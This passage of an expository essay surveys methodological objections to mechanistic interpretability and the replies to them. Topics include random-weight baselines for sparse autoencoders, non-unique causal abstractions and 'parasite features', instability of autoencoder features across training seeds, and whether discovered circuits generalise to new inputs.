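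Random weights can produce such items because they keep the vectors for different words distinct. Every occurrence of "boy" starts from the same vector, so an autoencoder can give "boy" its own easily described item. Heap and colleagues also measured the entropy of each item's activity over tokens, which is 0 if one token accounts for all the activity and log 8 if eight tokens share it equally. The entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Training had produced more abstract items, a difference that the description scores did not show.

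Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found another difference between GPT-2 and a version of it with random weights. They trained autoencoders repeatedly on each. Many of the trained model's features reappeared in nearly every run, but few of the random model's did, even though descriptions of the random model's features could still score highly.

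Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed part of the autoencoder at its random starting values, or kept its directions close to those values, and trained the rest.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
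| Identifying a concept from few items | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The objection in the last row is the most troubling, because defenders of interpretability usually answer it with causal tests. In the test here, the program replaces some of the items for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place the city in Japan but still give its language as French.

However, the autoencoder that edited so well was not very random. Its directions could move until their cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. That is far enough to gain a component of 0.6 along any direction that training favours, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, editing scored only 0.57 to 0.62. Learned directions therefore matter, but the score of about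 0.6 still calls for caution, because the editing procedure also learns which items to swap and can often find a combination that works among 73,728 random directions.

The objection still defeats any argument that rests only on readable descriptions. Comparing the network with one that has random weights answers the objection, and this now takes little enough computation to be routine.

### The observer's part, again

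Kolen and Pollack argued that the way an observer divides up a system can create the machine he finds in it. This objection has become stronger since the 1990s, because researchers now often start with an algorithm and search the network for it.

Suppose an algorithm for adding two numbers has a variable for "carry the one". The researcher fits a map that rewrites each hidden activation pattern in new coordinates, and assigns some of those coordinates to the variable. The researcher then runs the network on two sums, copies the assigned coordinates from one run to the other, and converts the result back into hidden activations. If the network's answer usually matches the algorithm's answer when the carry variable is copied in the same way, the researcher concludes that the network carries out the algorithm.

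Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test can't show which algorithm a network uses if the map can take any form. Under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden patterns, and that some hidden pattern produces each possible output. The coordinates copied from one run and those left over from the other can then identify both inputs, so the map can act as a lookup table that converts each combination into a pattern giving the answer the algorithm requires.

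Their experiments went further than the proof and included networks that could not do the task they were tested on. One task was to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob had a mango. Bob gave it to". The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the first or second person named was the giver. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly fitted Pythia models with random weights.

The usual reply is to restrict the map to rotations of the hidden space, assuming that networks encode variables along straight directions. With this restriction, the fit improved during training roughly as the model's own performance did. The flexible maps also failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that weren't used to fit them. Both checks help, but nobody has shown that networks encode everything along straight directions, and there is evidence that they encode some concepts in other ways.

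Even a rotation can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a network with a unit that encodes the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. Another direction encodes number and determines the verb. Here are some invented values, where the verb is plural if the number is above zero:

| Hidden pattern | Gender | Number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
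| "man" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| "woman" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| "man", with the sum from "woman" | 0 | 0.5 | are |

A rotation by 45 degrees gives one coordinate proportional to gender plus number and another proportional to gender minus number. The sum is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman", and the difference is −0.5 for "man". Copying the sum from "woman" to "man" and leaving the difference alone gives the last row. The swap makes the network appear to use gender to choose between "is" and "are", although gender has no effect. The authors call such a false variable a parasite feature.

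Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in real models, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia 1B, swapping the gender of the subject changed the number of the verb. A more plausible case was the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. After the model read "The sum of 27 and 64 is", swapping in the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. At the most successful layer, such swaps usually worked. But when they removed the two-dimensional plane that contained the supposed carry, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Later layers might have compensated, but the method could also use the carry to change answers by amounts other than ten, which no sensible account of addition predicts.

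The shape of the plane gave a further check. For the carry, one direction separated the inputs and a perpendicular direction controlled the answer. For ordinary number agreement, the patterns for singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs. Patching whole outputs, as Yang and colleagues did with attention heads, avoids the problem in another way. Copying both values from "woman" in the example gives the pattern for "woman", so the verb stays "is".

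Several explanations may also pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of a network that computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each. They found 85 circuits, or subsets of the network's units and connections, that gave every right answer on their own. They could interpret the hidden units in each circuit as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways.

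One unit can have two interpretations. Suppose its activity is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 0.9 when both are on. If activity above 0.3 counts as "on", the unit computes "or", but if the threshold is 0.7, it computes "and". Méloux and colleagues also started with two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect ways to map them onto the network, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000.

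These totals exaggerate the problem. When several circuits can each do the job, some may be spare copies, in which case all of them are real. Exclusive-or also has only four input patterns, which leaves little evidence for choosing between interpretations. The totals fell when the networks had to compute more gates at once, at least up to four. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

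Defenders can reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control what the network does. That may be enough for an engineer, but it does not help settle whether a network contains symbols, because the rival explanations describe different algorithms.

In language models, the circuit a researcher finds can depend on the method used. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains one reason. If an answer requires two units together, corrupting either one spoils it, but restoring only one in a corrupted run does not repair it, so a researcher who only restores units will miss most circuits of this kind. If either unit is enough, restoring one repairs the answer but corrupting one changes nothing, so a researcher who only corrupts units will miss the circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that equally defensible choices of method led to different circuits,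 which were not functionally interchangeable. Some of the variation is probably noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits from resampled data could overlap little, but notes that this instability does not rule out a unique circuit.

### Looking for separate parts

Cluster analysis draws a tree even when there are no clusters, and a sparse autoencoder produces a list of separate items even when the network's activity isn't made up of them. The autoencoder also assumes that each item is usually off. If a network represents something as a quantity that is always present, the autoencoder might break it into artificial pieces or miss it altogether.

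Many people had suspected that autoencoder items active on more than a tenth of tokens were faults in training. Sun and colleagues tested this in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions that these items span from the model's activation patterns, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no frequently active items. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary items, the new autoencoder did learn frequently active ones. The frequent activity was therefore in the language model, and the autoencoder had found it even though its training discourages such activity.

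Some of these items seem to track how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing one changed the spread of the model's predictions much more than removing random items did. The effect shrank when Sun and colleagues prevented the model from rescaling its vectors in response, which suggests that the model uses the item's direction to adjust its confidence. Confidence is a matter of degree, so there is no natural point at which such an item is off.

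The assumption that items are rarely active is thus partly wrong, but the method has still found the exceptions. The assumption that an item has one meaning is harder to defend, because the same researchers found pairs of items whose meanings changed from text to text.

Another reply is to build a network out of separate parts from the start. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a transformer in which only the most active neurons in a group stay on. A language model described 100 of the transformer's neurons and used the descriptions to predict when they would be active, with an accuracy of 0.866. An ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well scored 0.605, and guessing would score 0.5. However, random transformers can also do well on measures of this kind. Value units were an earlier example of the same strategy, because their bell-shaped curve encouraged bands to form. Such networks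 are easier to interpret, but they are weak evidence about networks built in the usual way.

### Another run, other units

Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not match hidden units across their three networks, and Elman and Zipser's units changed with each set of starting weights. A description of single units may therefore be true of only one training run. The problem is worse in one respect for sparse autoencoders, because the features can change when researchers retrain only the autoencoder and leave the language model the same.

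In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 items each on the same layer of Pythia 160M. Both saw the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired the items across the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its two items had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the weights that detect an item and the weights that write it back. Only 42% of the items were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 items, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the items in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

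Many unmatched items were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The closest partner the program could assign it in the other autoencoder responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model uses.

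Gerasimov and colleagues offer the most detailed reply. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that an item from one run reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the others. Just over half of the items reappeared in nearly all the other runs, and about a tenth in almost none. Removing unstable items harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to make up for their being active less often. Unstable items also tended to respond to punctuation and parts of words, while stable items more often stood for phrases or broader groups of meanings.

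These figures depend heavily on how strict the comparison is and how long training lasts. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) requires a cosine similarity above 0.9 and reports the lowest share, although the overlap was still rising with more training.

| Study | Items | Minimum cosine | Share that reappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 0.7, both sets of weights | 42% |
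| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 0.7, both sets of weights | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | 0.7, output weights only | about 75% |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | 16,384 | 0.9, output weights only | 20% |

More training does not remove the problem entirely. In GPT-2, the share of unstable items levelled off at about 8%. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable items, but it reproduced the model's activity less accurately.

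Even the unstable items have something in common from run to run. Suppose a model uses a whole plane of its hidden space, and one autoencoder covers that plane with items pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another run might produce items at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each set can reproduce every point in the plane with positive strengths, but the closest items in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of only 0.5, so none of them match. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this ambiguity. The directions that best summarised the unstable items in one run also summarised those in other runs well. In artificial data where they had placed 20 of 100 features in one plane, autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly but rarely found the same items within the plane.

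The objection applies to many individual items but much less to the space they cover together, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg's advice to look at groups of units still holds. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests a further check, removing each of two matched items to see whether the output changes in the same way. In an image model, more pairs passed in layer 11 than in layer 6.

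### Rules outside the training set

The logic network's version of modus ponens left out a condition because none of the 576 arguments required it. A rule that fits a closed set of examples perfectly may still fail on a new one, and nobody reported testing that network on new arguments.

Modern researchers can test a mechanism on new material more easily. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) does this for a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects, a task much like the one Elman set his network. The sentences have another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys next to the counter are". The researchers replaced the circuit's activity with its activity when a singular subject was made plural, or the reverse, and measured how much this changed the model's preference between singular and plural verbs.

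With 13 new subjects, the model initially preferred the correct form by 3.69. After the swap, it preferred the other form by 2.26. If the sentence had really contained the other subject, the preference would have been 3.58. The swap therefore produced

(3.69 + 2.26) / (3.69 + 3.58) = 82%

of the full change. For 36 new pairs of verbs the figure was 85%. The circuit also worked in other types of sentence, but not when an adverb followed the intervening noun. If the model still chooses the right verb in those sentences, it must do so in some other way, and the circuit is only part of the explanation.

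Results elsewhere are mixed. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) uses one set of questions to identify a circuit for finding answers in a given text. Removing that circuit also greatly reduced accuracy on three other sets of questions. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studies a model that works through proofs. The paper's best results did not carry over to problems in a different format or to longer chains of reasoning.

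Knowing a mechanism can also help predict where a model will go wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, on tasks that included manipulating symbols and recalling facts. One of their two methods checks whether the variables in a known mechanism take the values they should, and the other uses those values to predict whether the answer will be right. On unfamiliar kinds of input, both did better than methods that used internal features without regard to their causal role.

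*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for arithmetic. The researchers used problems written in numerals to locate a circuit, then gave the models problems in three verbal formats. The models almost always got a verbal problem wrong when they did not use the circuit, and sometimes got it wrong even when they did.
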